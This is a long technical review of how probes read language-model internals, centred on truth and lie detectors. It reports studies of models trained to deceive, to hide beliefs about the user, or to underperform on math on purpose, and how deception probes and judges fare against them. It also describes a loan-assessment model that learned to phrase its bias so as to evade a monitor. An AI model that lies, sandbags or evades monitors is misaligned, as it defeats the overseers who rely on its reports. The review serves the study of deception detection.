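Llama scored higher on four of the five ordinary datasets than on the original schemas. But it beat Maverick by 11 points on the schemas and trailed it by 3 to 11 points on ordinary text. Maverick's training accounts for some of its lead on ordinary text, since a version trained on PreCo reached only 71% on OntoNotes, well below Llama. However, the version in the table was trained on OntoNotes and still beat Llama on the four other ordinary datasets.

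Memorization might inflate Llama's score on the original schemas, because up to 30% of them may appear in the training data of Llama and other models, according to an earlier estimate. Memorization is less likely to explain Llama's 20-point lead on Winogrande, where the estimated overlap with training data is close to zero.

Porada and Cheung also tested whether Llama was failing to use gender and number, which often identify the right candidate in ordinary text but never in a Winograd schema. Stating the gender in the prompt raised accuracy on one dataset from 86% to only 87%, and stating the number did not help.

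They suggest another explanation, which they did not test. In a Winograd schema, replacing the pronoun with the correct candidate also gives the more plausible sentence. For example, "Jim yelled at Kevin because Jim was so upset" is more plausible than the same sentence with "Kevin was so upset". Language models make similar comparisons in training, and doing so doesn't require a general feature for "these expressions refer to the same person". If a model solves schemas this way, it may have no such feature for a probe to find.

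Success on the schemas is therefore evidence of knowledge about people and events, but weak evidence for a general representation of coreference. Porada and Cheung trained no probes, so their results do not show that the feature is missing. One test is not enough to establish a general ability. *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding* (Porada, 2025) finds that language models do well on standard benchmarks but often fail when the context changes slightly.

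### Word overlap in entailment data

Conclusions that follow from a premise often reuse its words, so a model can score well on some entailment datasets by answering YES whenever the overlap is high. "The lawyer thanked the nurse" and "The nurse thanked the lawyer" contain the same words, but neither entails the other. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) introduces a challenge set to diagnose such heuristics. Word overlap helps predict the answer even on more carefully written items, such as the logic items of Villuri and colleagues.

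A model that relied on word overlap could be right on most items while a probe for who thanked whom correctly found nothing. Researchers can check for this by testing the model on sentences with exchanged roles, where overlap doesn't help. If accuracy drops sharply, the model was probably relying on overlap. If accuracy holds up, the model must be using some information about roles, and the probe's failure needs another explanation.

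### Looking too early or at the wrong token

Nadaf also compared the layer where adding a function vector worked best with the first layer where the logit lens could show the answer. The steering layers are averaged over wordings, and each of these models has 32 layers.

| Model and task | Best layer for steering | First layer where the lens passes |
|---|---|---|
| Llama base, plurals | 8.0 | 24 |
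| Llama instruct, past tenses | 13.8 | 24 |
| Llama instruct, capitals | 5.2 | 30 |
| Llama base, capitals | 6.5 | None |

Across all combinations with both measurements, the median gap was 12 layers and the largest was 26. Someone who applied the logit lens only to the steering layer would usually find no answer there, even when the model later produces one.

The lens can also fail on an answer that is present in another format, so the gap does not measure how long the model takes to compute the answer. In Llama's instruction-tuned model, the trained probe did best on capitals at layer 14, where it reached 30.6% against 4.2% for the random-label control. The lens passed 16 layers later. For first letters in Gemma's instruction-tuned model, by contrast, the probe peaked at layer 38 of 42, which fits the model computing the feature late.

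The choice of token matters as much as the choice of layer. Doan and colleagues found that swapping the claim's polarity worked far better at the end of the claim than at the answer position. If they had searched only the answer position, polarity would have looked nearly irrelevant.

A feature can also be spread over several tokens so that no single one reveals it. Suppose one token encodes the gender of a pronoun, another encodes the gender of a name, and the feature is whether they match. If all four combinations are equally common, neither token alone predicts a match, so a probe has to receive both vectors to find the feature.

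### From probe failure to a look-up table

Philosophers and cognitive scientists disagree about whether language models process representations at all or only memorize and look up responses. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, argues that representations drive at least part of their behavior. On this account, an internal state represents a feature if it meets four conditions:

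- The state carries information about the feature.
- The system can use that information.
- Using it enables robust behavior related to the feature, which means behavior that survives small changes in conditions.
- The state plays a causal role in the mechanism that produces this behavior.

A successful probe establishes only the first condition, and a failed probe doesn't refute it. Yetman defines information as mutual information, so any reduction in uncertainty counts, even if extracting it requires a complex decoder. Yetman also treats the four conditions as sufficient but leaves open whether they are necessary, so a state that fails one of them might still be a representation.

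Robustness differs from accuracy here. In Yetman's example, a person who holds a map upside down reliably gets lost but still has a map. The model that separated valid from invalid conclusions but gave each group the wrong letter is similar.

Defenders of the look-up view could reply that repeated failure has to count for something. It does, and Bayes' rule gives the amount. The odds that the feature is absent should be multiplied by

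P(probe fails | feature absent) / P(probe fails | feature present)

Suppose a probe detects a feature 80% of the time when it is present and 5% of the time when it is absent. A negative result is then 4.75 times as likely when the feature is absent as when it is present (0.95/0.20), so it raises a 50% probability of absence to 83%. If the probe detects only 20% of present features, the ratio is about 1.2, and the probability rises only to 54%. The same calculation applies when a lie detector detects no deception.

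Repeating the test helps only if the failures are independent. Five independent failures of the better probe would multiply the odds by about 2,400. But five linear probes trained on the same layer will all miss the same nonlinear code, so together they may add little to the first failure. Changing the kind of probe, the layer or the token provides more evidence than running the same test again.

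Even strong evidence that a model lacks a feature would not show that it uses a look-up table, since it could be using a different feature. Looking up an answer can also involve representation. For example, to retrieve a capital in response to differently worded questions, a model first has to identify the country.

Behavior on new cases is a more direct test of memorization. The fine-tuned BERT solved most negated items with new word pairs, which it could not have looked up in a table of memorized pairs. Function vectors that work across wordings are similarly hard to explain with a table of whole sentences. Neither result rules out smaller tables, such as one of facts about single words.

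### What a negative result must report

In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) tried and failed to use hidden-state probes to find the step at which a wrong solution to a math problem becomes unrecoverable. To label this step, they restarted Qwen3 from successive points in the solution and counted how often it still reached the right answer. The critical step is the one after which this share stays at or below 10%.

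In all ten runs on the 4-billion-parameter model, a probe trained to predict that step failed to beat a rule based only on the length of the solution. An average of five such probes beat the rule under one of two training settings. Subhnil and colleagues therefore limit their conclusion to the probes, labels, layers and data they tried.

They also showed that the same two layers contain some relevant information, since a probe on those layers predicted whether the final answer was right with an AUC of 0.81. This is a weak positive control, because a classifier that used only the text reached 0.77 to 0.78. They had also selected the layers for predicting final correctness, not for finding the critical step. Because the label for that step depends on how later attempts turn out, the activations up to the step may not determine it, in which case no probe could succeed.

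A negative result needs at least the following details:

- The classes of probe, with a trained linear probe and a nonlinear one among them. Without the linear probe, a success by the nonlinear one says little about how the model encodes the feature.
- The layers, with a score for each.
- The token positions, and whether the probe could combine several of them.
- The number of independent test items, with a confidence interval. At an accuracy near 50%, the 95% interval is roughly ±10 percentage points for 100 items and ±3 for 1,200. Nadaf's probes had 80 to 150 test examples per task, but these were fewer than 20 different words in eight wordings each, so the effective number is smaller.
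- A positive control, in which the same procedure finds a feature that is known to be present and about as hard to detect.

Nadaf's results for plurals show why a positive control is needed. In the two Gemma models, the logit lens had the right plural in its top ten 80% and 90% of the time, while the two-layer probe scored zero in both. Nearly every noun has its own plural, so the probe's training labels probably didn't include the plurals of held-out nouns, and it could not have learned to predict them.

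## Tests of truth and lie probes

A truth probe is a classifier trained to separate true from false statements using a model's activations. It could serve as a lie detector if it tracked what the model represents as true even when the model's output differs. Negation is an obvious first test, because anyone who knows that "Paris is in Italy" is false also knows that "Paris is not in Italy" is true. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023), Levinstein and Herrmann repeated two earlier probing studies and found that the probes failed on negated statements. In *Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024), Schouten, Bloem and colleagues reported that the probes failed even when their training data included negated statements.

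### Two directions for truth

One of the methods that Levinstein and Herrmann tested, contrast-consistent search, needs no labels. It takes the activations *x*⁺ for a statement and *x*⁻ for its negation, and trains a probe *f* so that

f(x⁺) + f(x⁻) = 1

with neither value near one half. Truth has this property, but so does any other feature that switches when "not" enters the sentence, such as whether most people would agree with it. Schouten and colleagues cite a proof by Farquhar and colleagues (2023) that for every probe of this kind, an arbitrary one fits the training objective equally well.

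Probes trained on labeled statements can fail for another reason, which Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler identified in *Truth is Universal* (2024). They found that models separate true from false statements along two directions. Let τ be +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let *p* again be the polarity (+1 if affirmative, −1 if negated). The activation vector is then roughly

h ≈ μ + τ t_G + τ p t_P

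where μ is an average that doesn't depend on truth. The direction t_G points towards truth in every statement, whereas t_P points towards truth in affirmative statements and away from it in negated ones.

A probe that compares the average activations of true and false affirmative statements learns the sum t_G + t_P. Among negated statements, the two averages differ by 2(t_G − t_P), so the probe's average scores differ by

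2(t_G + t_P) · (t_G − t_P) = 2(|t_G|² − |t_P|²)

The probe works on negated statements if t_G is longer than t_P. If t_P is longer, the probe ranks false negated statements above true ones. Training on both affirmative and negated statements can isolate t_G. Bürger and colleagues found the same two directions in Gemma, Llama and Mistral models, and these directions were also enough for statements joined by "and" or "or" and for statements in German.

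Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, reply to Levinstein and Herrmann that whether probes transfer to negated statements depends on the model. They trained four kinds of probe on affirmative statements about six topics, such as cities and inventors, and tested them on the statements' negations. The probes failed on all six topics in Llama 2 7B. They succeeded on four topics in both Llama 2 13B and Llama 3.1 8B, on five in the base version of Llama 3.1 70B, and on all six in its instruction-tuned version. In the stronger models, the kind of probe made little difference. Bao and colleagues attribute the failures to weaker models' inconsistent representation of truth, not to the probes.

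The trend is clear, but it doesn't establish inconsistency. By the formula above, a probe trained on affirmative statements can fail even in a model with a good t_G. Bürger and colleagues found both directions in the chat version of Llama 2 13B, yet Bao and colleagues' probes failed on two topics in that model. The test also set a low bar for success, since any AUC above 0.5 counted. And because it used only affirmative statements for training, it doesn't address the harder finding that probes failed even after training on negated statements as well.

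### Lies with a verified belief behind them

On the usual definition, a model lies when it says something it believes to be false. Testing a lie detector therefore requires models whose beliefs the researchers know. Many tests use model organisms, which are models trained to have a known trait. But Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), of the UK's AI Security Institute, point out in *Did you lie?* that a model trained to claim that the sky is green isn't necessarily lying. It may have come to believe the claim or learned the answer as a reflex. They examined seven families of existing organisms and, for most, found little evidence that the organisms held the beliefs they were supposed to be lying about.

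They therefore trained 13 new organisms from two reasoning models, Qwen 3.5 27B and Qwen 3.6 27B. They described a hidden trait in a system prompt (the instructions that come before a conversation) and collected the model's reasoning and answers. Another model lightly edited these, and they then fine-tuned the original model on the edited text without the system prompt. One organism believes that the user is female. It uses feminine forms when it translates the user's sentences into French, but denies knowing the user's gender when asked. Another deliberately does badly on math questions in English.

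Each organism states its belief in its written reasoning, and Cooney and colleagues discarded responses that left it out. Because a model can learn to write such reasoning without holding the belief, they also tried questions unlike those in training. Organisms with a belief about the user's gender acted on it in 60% of these questions when built on Qwen 3.5 and in 78% when built on Qwen 3.6. On 94% of new math questions, the math organisms reasoned about underperforming.

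The study compares four detectors:

- A judge, GPT-5.5 Pro, reads the conversation, including the model's reasoning, and grades from 0 to 10 how confident it is that the model lied. A grade of 8 or more counts as a lie.
- A deception probe, built by a method of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025), averages its scores over the tokens of the answer.
- A "did you lie?" probe uses the activations at the model's YES or NO after that follow-up question.
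- A classifier without access to the activations uses the model's margins on 50 unrelated yes-or-no questions that follow the answer.

Cooney and colleagues first tested the detectors on lies that a system prompt instructed the model to tell. They kept only trivia questions that the model answered correctly under a neutral prompt, which they took as evidence that it believed the right answer. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) similarly counts a reply as a lie if the model was instructed to deceive and gave a wrong answer to a question it otherwise answers correctly. Across 31 open models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters, all four detectors did better on more capable models (rank correlations of 0.41 to 0.71).

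Three of the four did much worse on the trained organisms. The table gives median balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of lies detected and the share of honest answers identified as honest. Random guessing gives 0.5.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained organisms | AUC, prompted lies | AUC, trained organisms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deception probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
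| "Did you lie?" probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

Part of this drop comes from where the thresholds were set. Cooney and colleagues set each threshold so that the detector would flag 1% of ordinary responses, which may not be the threshold that best separates lies from honest answers. If the scores were normally distributed with equal spread, an AUC of 0.75 would allow a balanced accuracy of about 0.68. The deception probe's balanced accuracy is only 0.52, so although it still ranks lies above honest answers fairly often, it flags either almost none of the responses or almost all of them. Its AUC is as high as that of the "did you lie?" probe, whose higher accuracy may come mostly from a better-placed threshold. A new threshold would not restore the original performance, though, because the AUCs also fell.

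Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported that their probe caught at least 96% of deceptive responses with 1% false alarms. Cooney and colleagues found an error in the code that set the probe's threshold, and when they corrected it, the detection rate fell to 73.2%.

Training also doesn't explain the whole drop. When Cooney and colleagues put the secret about the user's gender into a system prompt instead of training the model on it, the deception probe and the classifier based on unrelated questions again had near-chance accuracy. These two detectors apparently can't detect this kind of lie, whether the model was trained or prompted to tell it. The "did you lie?" probe reached 0.85 on the prompted version, so fine-tuning is a plausible cause of its drop.

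The judge did best on the organisms, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82, but the selection of test cases favored it. Cooney and colleagues had removed responses in which the reasoning didn't reveal the belief, and the judge also reads the reasoning. This filter would have excluded an organism that lied without mentioning the truth in its reasoning. Cooney and colleagues acknowledge this bias and a circularity behind it, since showing that a model holds a hidden belief is already a kind of lie detection. No organism was trained to evade the detectors, so the detectors could do worse on a model that was.

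### Whose belief counts as the model's

Cooney and colleagues warn that a model told to play a role may sincerely adopt the role's beliefs, in which case its false statements would not be lies. Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues avoided this problem in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (September 2026) by defining a model's default belief as the stance that its ordinary assistant persona takes consistently when it has no incentive to lie. They checked for consistency by sampling five answers to each question. Under their definition, a model playing a flat-earther is lying when it calls the Earth flat, even though it is faithful to the role. They chose this definition for safety reasons, because users receive the same false information whatever the model's reason for giving it.

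Von Klinski and colleagues' dataset contains 8,916 responses from Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B. Each model answered the same questions as a helpful assistant and as one of 15 characters with false beliefs, including a conspiracy theorist and a medieval physician. Because every false answer comes from a character, a probe could score perfectly by detecting the system prompt. They therefore made a second version, in which they inserted both the true and the false answer after the character's prompt.

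They also built three tests in which truth runs against something that usually accompanies it:

- Likelihood: examples in the prompt reward wrong answers, which makes the wrong answer likelier than the right one.
- Persona belief: the prompt says that a character privately believes something false, for instance that 7 × 6 = 13.
- Compliance: the right answer breaks an instruction about format. If the model must answer 7 + 6 in square brackets, "(13)" is true but disobedient, while "[11]" is false and obedient.

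The table gives AUCs on Llama for five of the probes. A value near 0 means the probe ranked the false answers as truer than the true ones.

| Probe | Separate prompts | Same character prompt | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deception probe (honest against dishonest instructions) | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
| "Did you lie?" probe | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
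| Truth probe, adapted to chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| Lie probe trained under identical prompts | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
| New probe | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The "did you lie?" probe does worst under the shared prompt when lies are defined by the default beliefs. The characters hold exactly the opposite beliefs on these questions, and when lies are defined by the characters' beliefs, the same scores have an AUC of 0.672. The probe may be following the beliefs of whichever character the model is playing, much as a flat-earther who had just called the Earth round would probably say that was a lie.

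Such a defense is weaker for the compliance test, because the model plays no character in it. All but one of the earlier probes scored below chance on this test, and the exception ranked answers backwards in two of the other four tests. These probes had been trained on data in which honest answers were usually also obedient, and when honesty and obedience conflicted, their scores tracked obedience.

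The new probe was trained on the same kind of simple facts as the adapted truth probe. Von Klinski and colleagues added yes-or-no questions with a system prompt requiring the wrong answer, and labeled both possible answers by whether they were factually correct. As they note, perfect scores on the three special tests are unsurprising after this training. The score of 0.976 under the shared character prompt is better evidence, since the training data contained no characters of this kind, and the probe scored at least 0.900 on all three models.

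Other coincidences probably remain. In Gemma 4, the "did you lie?" probe was nearly perfect on all three special tests, yet scored 0.171 under the shared character prompt. Von Klinski and colleagues also kept only questions that the assistant answers correctly by default, so the model's default belief matches the facts on every item. The results therefore cannot show whether the new probe would follow the belief or the facts on a question that the model sincerely gets wrong.

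### What a probe can learn from a truthful model

Jayabahu (2026) studied this kind of coincidence in a game in *The Truth Was Never Gone*. The system prompt states a secret bit, 0 or 1, and the model should report it to an ally but give a rival the opposite value. Each prompt assigns new letters to the two values, so the model cannot succeed by always choosing one letter.

Suppose a researcher trains a truth probe only on conversations with allies. In every one of them, the true bit is also the answer that the game calls for. The two labels are identical, so a probe for the truth and a probe for the prescribed answer would come out of training as the same probe. Jayabahu calls this perfect aliasing. With rivals the two labels are opposites, which means that for any such probe

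AUC for the truth = 1 − AUC for the prescribed answer

An AUC near 0 on deceptive conversations might suggest that the model has hidden or erased the truth. It is equally what one would see from a probe that had learned "what I am supposed to say" and was still working perfectly. (For a model that always follows the rules of the game, that is also what it will say.)

Jayabahu compared probes trained on allies alone with probes trained on allies and rivals together, and tested both on new conversations with rivals. The table gives AUCs for the true bit at the last layer.

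| Model | False answers to rivals | Trained on allies only | Trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, rewarded for deceiving rivals (three runs) | 100% | 0.006 | 1.000 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, rewarded for deceiving rivals | 100% | 0.056 | 1.000 |
| Gemma 2 9B, only told to deceive rivals | 79.7% | 0.015 | 1.000 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, gives rivals the same value every time | 46.5% | 0.815 | 1.000 |
| Mistral 7B, gives rivals the same value every time | 53.5% | 0.969 | 1.000 |

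In the first three rows, the truth was decodable, but a researcher with the wrong training data would have missed it. The last two rows show that aliasing doesn't always make a probe invert. The ally conversations are compatible with either outcome, and which one occurs depends on the model and can even depend on small differences in training. With one wording of the system prompt in Llama 3.1 8B, two probes that were both perfect on allies scored 0.080 and 0.986 on the same rivals.

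Jayabahu notes that this problem has the same structure as the one with negation. The listener's role corresponds to polarity, and training on allies alone is like training on affirmative statements alone. In both cases, the training data must include both contexts to distinguish a direction for truth from one that reverses with the context.

Something other than the separated labels may have caused the jump from 0.006 to 1.000. The second probe was trained on about twice as many examples, including labeled conversations with rivals, and Jayabahu didn't compare probes trained on equal amounts of data. The bit also appears in the prompt, so the probe may be reading a stored copy of the text rather than something the model worked out. In a harder version, the model had to infer the bit by comparing the lengths of two queues. The probe was then at chance through layer 16 of Gemma and rose to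 1.000 in later layers, which is evidence against simple copying. But in a repeat of that version, the model deceived rivals only 54.5% of the time, so the inferred bit has not been tested in a model that deceives reliably. The remedy also requires labeled examples of the model's deception, which nobody has for a model that has not yet been caught deceiving.

In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, Kumar (2026) fixed a related failure by using more varied training data. The original probes separated responses under honest and deceptive instructions almost perfectly, but did worse when the model also had to write in a particular style, such as a pirate's. Kumar added examples in four styles to the training data and tested the probe on four others. In Gemma 3 27B, the average AUC on the new styles rose from 0.921 to 0.983. The paper presents this as a recovery from 0.485, but that figure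 comes from a different layer. The failure was modest at the layer where Kumar compared the two probes.

The repaired probe may not detect lies, because every deceptive example came from a deceptive system prompt. In 29 to 41% of these examples, the model answered correctly despite its instructions. Before the styles were added, the 27B probe scored 1.000 on examples where the model had lied and 0.998 on those where it might not have. These scores make it unlikely that the probe depended on the answer being false, and it may have detected the model's instructions instead. Varying the styles removes the link between deception and style, but deception is still linked to the prompt.

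### Removing the features behind a truth probe

Even if a probe tracks truth, the model's answers may barely depend on what it reads. Jayabahu pushed activations in the reward-trained Gemma model along the direction of the probe that scored 1.000, and at most 2 of 1,000 answers became truthful. A larger push had more effect in Qwen2.5 14B, which answered truthfully in 56.9% of the cases with a true bit of 1. However, the push was the same in every conversation, so it could also have created a preference for answering "1".

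*Decodability is Not Causality* examines the t_G direction of Bürger and colleagues in Gemma 2 9B when a prompt instructs the model to answer factual true-or-false questions incorrectly. Under this prompt, the direction separated true from false statements with an AUC of 0.98. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder to split the activations at layer 20 into 16,384 features. They ranked the features by how closely they align with the probe's direction and, separately, by how sensitive the model's margin between "True" and "False" is to them. Only about 12% of the top features appeared in both rankings, though this is far more than chance would produce.

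They then removed groups of features and counted how often the answer changed. Removing features that ranked high on both lists changed 13% of answers with 16 features and 27% with 54. Removing features that ranked high only for the probe changed 6%, and removing random ones changed 1%. In a fairer comparison, they chose the features using half of the statements and tested them on the other half. The gap was smaller: removing shared features changed 12.2% of answers, and removing probe-only features changed 8.5%.

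The shared features had some built-in advantage, because the researchers had selected them partly for their influence on the margin. But sensitivity alone was also a poor predictor of which features would change answers, since the top-ranked features by that measure changed only 5.4% of them. Removing the probe's whole direction changed 18.1% of answers, so the truth probe had found something that affects the model's output.

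Removing the shared features changes the model's answers without making it more honest. On 800 statements, removing 16 shared features changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 the other way, partly because the model had originally answered "True" 710 times. Accuracy fell from 40.3% to 33.0%, so about 74 of the 90 changes turned a right answer into a wrong one. The model had been told to answer incorrectly, so the removal made it more deceptive, if anything.

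Removing 96 shared features reduced the average margin in favor of "True" from 2.28 to 0.10. The removal therefore seems to have pushed answers towards "False" in general, much as a new threshold would, and changed those that had been near the boundary. The shared features seem to contribute evidence for answering "True", but the experiment doesn't show that they are part of a decision to deceive.

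### Retracting an answer

The strongest evidence that a belief direction matters to behavior concerns retraction, in which a model takes back a wrong answer without being asked. Yang and Jia (2025) studied this in *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?*, using mistakes that the model could recognize in a separate conversation. For example, a model might name Hillary Clinton as a politician born in New York City, but give a different birthplace when asked separately where she was born. Across three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and two sets of questions, the models retracted between 1.5% and 26% of these answers.

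Yang and Jia trained linear probes on correct and incorrect answers to general trivia questions, with no examples of retraction. On the models' own mistakes, the probes were better at predicting whether the model would retract an answer than whether the answer was correct. Models tended to retract answers the probe classified as disbelieved and stand by those it classified as believed. A model's uncertainty was a much weaker predictor of retraction. Yang and Jia conclude that a model often believes a wrong answer when it gives it, even though it would reject that answer if asked about it separately.

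To test whether the belief causes the retraction, the researchers computed the difference between the average activations for correct and incorrect trivia answers. They then added a multiple of this difference to the activations at the end of a new answer, or subtracted it from them.

Steering towards disbelief raised the retraction rate above 70% in all three models, and steering towards belief reduced it to almost zero. Steering also changed whether the model kept writing after its answer. On one set of questions, Llama 3.1 8B stopped right after its answer in 74% of cases, but in only 0.2% when steered towards disbelief. A model that has stopped can't retract anything, so Yang and Jia added the word "is" after the answer to make the model continue.

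| Steering of Llama 3.1 8B, with "is" added | Wrong answers retracted | Retractions that were justified |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.4% | 82.5% |
| Towards disbelief | 97.2% | 50.3% |
| Towards belief | 32.1% | 98.5% |

The direction still had a large effect, so it does more than make the model continue its response. Where the last column shows that only half of the retractions were justified, the model must have retracted nearly all its correct answers too, because about half of the answers in the test were wrong. Steering makes the model act as if it disbelieved the answer, regardless of what information it has about that answer. To get useful retractions, Yang and Jia used a separate probe to judge each answer and steered only where necessary. Llama then retracted 74% of its wrong answers instead of 26%, and 81% of its retractions were justified. As with KAPPA on multiple-choice questions,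 part of the improvement comes from a trained classifier that judges the answers.

These effects are compatible with the weak ones in the deception experiments. Yang and Jia searched by hand for settings that worked and steered several layers at once, whereas the Gemma experiment removed the truth direction at a single layer. Belief may also affect retraction more directly than it affects whether a model obeys an instruction to lie. After Yang and Jia fine-tuned Llama to retract its mistakes, the old direction still controlled retraction, and the original probes tracked correctness better than before. The fine-tuning seems to have changed what the model believed about its answers more than how belief leads to retraction.

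Schouten and colleagues tested whether belief directions play a similar causal role in entailment. They gave models a premise such as "Four children are playing in some water" and a hypothesis such as "The children are wet". Then they moved the activations for the premise along a belief direction and checked whether the probe reading for the hypothesis also changed. Their results suggest that belief directions help carry information from one sentence to the next. But they measured the effect on the hypothesis along the same direction rather than by the model's answer, and the probe readings also changed with premises that should have made no difference.

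The work on retraction complicates the definition of a lie. A model might name the wrong politician and believe its answer at that moment, yet know the right one in another conversation. Under Cooney and colleagues' definition, the model is mistaken rather than lying, because a lie requires it to know the truth in the context where it speaks. Some earlier studies counted a model as lying if it held the contrary belief in any context. Under that broader definition, even a probe that perfectly read the model's belief at that moment would miss the lie.

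## What a probe reading supports in an audit of beliefs and intentions

A probe reading is evidence of a model's belief only if the decoded state is a belief, and philosophers disagree about what that requires. After finding that truth probes failed on negated statements, the same two researchers proposed conditions that a better candidate would have to meet. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, list four, each a matter of degree:

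- Accuracy: the readings are mostly right on questions where the model should have true beliefs.
- Coherence: the readings are logically consistent and don't change when a sentence is rephrased.
- Uniformity: the same way of decoding works across subjects, such as the locations of cities and the sizes of numbers.
- Use: the model draws on the state to produce its output, in the way one would expect of a belief.

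Accuracy is not enough because researchers can test it only on settled questions, where truth coincides with other features, such as being easy to verify online. They can test coherence on open questions too. Nobody knows whether the Milky Way has an even number of stars, but a probe that accepts "even" should reject "odd". However, features other than truth can also pass this test, as happened with contrast-consistent search. Uniformity mainly helps the researcher, and Herrmann and Levinstein concede that a model without it could still track truth separately in different domains.

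For example, they imagine asking a model whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple out into the rain. An experimenter pushes the model's state for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsehood. If the model now recommends the newspaper, it was probably using that state as a belief. This prediction assumes that the model's goal is to help. True beliefs would be equally useful to a model whose goal is to deceive, but its answers would be different. Testing whether a model uses a belief therefore requires an assumption about its goals. Testing grammatical number doesn't, because "are" should become "is" when the subject changes from plural to singular, whatever the model's goals.

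Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, applied the four conditions to current models. They report that accuracy was strong in large models, that steering along probe directions reliably changed behavior, and that coherence was only moderate. Training probes on varied data produced directions that were consistent across domains.

### Belief as information or as disposition

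Villuri and colleagues use a less demanding definition, by which a model "knows" a verdict to the degree that a linear probe can predict it from the activations. By this definition, their YES-only model knows which conclusions are valid, whether or not it uses the information. Yetman takes no position on belief, but gives a reason to think that carrying information isn't enough even for representation. A street map carries information about which ink the printer had in stock, but it doesn't represent the ink, because nobody uses that information to navigate. By the same reasoning, a model's activations wouldn't represent a verdict that a probe can decode but that plays no part in the model's behavior.

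Dispositionalists define belief by what an agent is inclined to do. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) quotes the philosopher Robert Stalnaker, who says that to believe something is to be "disposed to act in ways that would tend to satisfy one's desires" if that thing were true. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) take a similar view in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*. They attribute a belief to a system to the extent that doing so predicts its behavior. On their view, an explicit internal representation may be sufficient for belief, but it isn't necessary.

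Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, turned this idea into a test that needs no activations. They gave models 500 cases in each of three areas: screening patients for kidney disease, finding the werewolf in a party game, and forecasting social science experiments. For every case they asked for 16 different responses, including probabilities, decisions and bets. They then tried to explain all 16 with a single number *z* between 0 and 1, the degree of belief. For a yes-or-no decision *j*, their model is

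log-odds of choosing yes = α_j + β_j × log-odds of *z*

With α = 3 and β = 1, for example, "yes" becomes the more likely choice once *z* exceeds about 5%. In the most capable models, a *z* inferred from some responses predicted the others well, with concordance (a generalization of AUC) between about 0.8 and 0.95. Weaker models were much less predictable. Allowing two hidden numbers instead of one brought no detectable improvement.

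The formula separates the belief *z* from a general preference for YES, which goes into α. A model could therefore answer YES to every plain question and still have beliefs that show in its probabilities or bets. The YES-only logic model may be such a model, since four worked examples brought out much of its ability to judge validity. If no question, bet or task ever brought out the verdict, a dispositionalist would deny that the model believed it, however well a probe could read it. Herrmann and Levinstein would also not call it a belief, because they require that the model use the information.

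The weakness of a purely behavioral test is that a model can lie consistently. If all 16 responses fit the same lie, the method will give the lie as the model's belief. Smith and colleagues recommend asking a question in several ways to establish what a model believes, but acknowledge that this may fail if the model keeps up a lie.

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, prove a related limit on training. They imagine a system that reads weather measurements and must say whether the sun was shining, which its developers can't observe. The system could learn to give its own best estimate or whatever answer the developers would mark as correct. If their marks are always right during training, both policies earn the same reward. Friedl and colleagues conclude that no training method that uses only feedback on behavior is guaranteed to produce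 an honest system. Their theorem does not establish how often such training fails.

This problem is a reason to look inside the model, but it also applies to trained probes. The labels for a truth probe come from questions that people can answer, so the probe may learn "what people would mark as correct". Evidence from inside the model can avoid the problem only if it does more than match those labels.

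### Intention has no answer key

Researchers can label statements for a truth probe without consulting the model. For example, they can check in an atlas whether Paris is in Italy. They have no such reference for what a model intends to do, and even its later behavior usually fits several intentions. Smith and colleagues point out that knowing any two of beliefs, desires and actions allows a guess at the third. Researchers can usually assume that an animal wants food or safety, but they are often unsure of both the beliefs and the desires of a language model.

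They define strategic deception as a systematic attempt to cause a false belief in order to achieve some outcome. A dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play misleads its owner, but it may just have learned that whining opens the door. If it keeps whining at an owner who is plainly skeptical, habit explains the whining better than strategic deception does.

The same doubt arises with a model that researchers trained to assess loan applications. They rewarded it for favoring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalized any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe the disfavored applicants more critically. It may have planned to evade the monitor, or it may only have acquired a habit of phrasing, and anyone labeling its transcripts to train a probe would face the same uncertainty.

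Most researchers get around the lack of labels by instructing a model to deceive. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) studied probes trained this way in Gemma 2 9B. Each training example combines a factual statement with an instruction to pretend to be either an honest or a deceptive person. The researchers supply the statement and leave out its last five tokens so that the probe can't rely on whether the full statement is true. They conclude that the probes detect deceptive intent. But the model generated none of the words in these examples, and only the instruction distinguishes the two classes, so the probe may have learned only to recognize an instruction to lie.

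Across 2,000 probes, the wording of the two instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in AUC, more than anything else Natarajan and colleagues varied. The layer explained 2.7% and the choice of facts 2.5%. The researchers therefore wrote instructions for particular kinds of deception, such as concealment, bluffing and lying under pressure, and tested the resulting probes on ten datasets.

| Test data | Default probe (AUC) | Best specialized probe (AUC) |
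|---|---|---|
| Lies under pressure about known facts | 0.374 | 0.697 |
| Deliberate underperformance | 0.518 | 0.657 |
| Disinformation | 0.842 | 0.901 |
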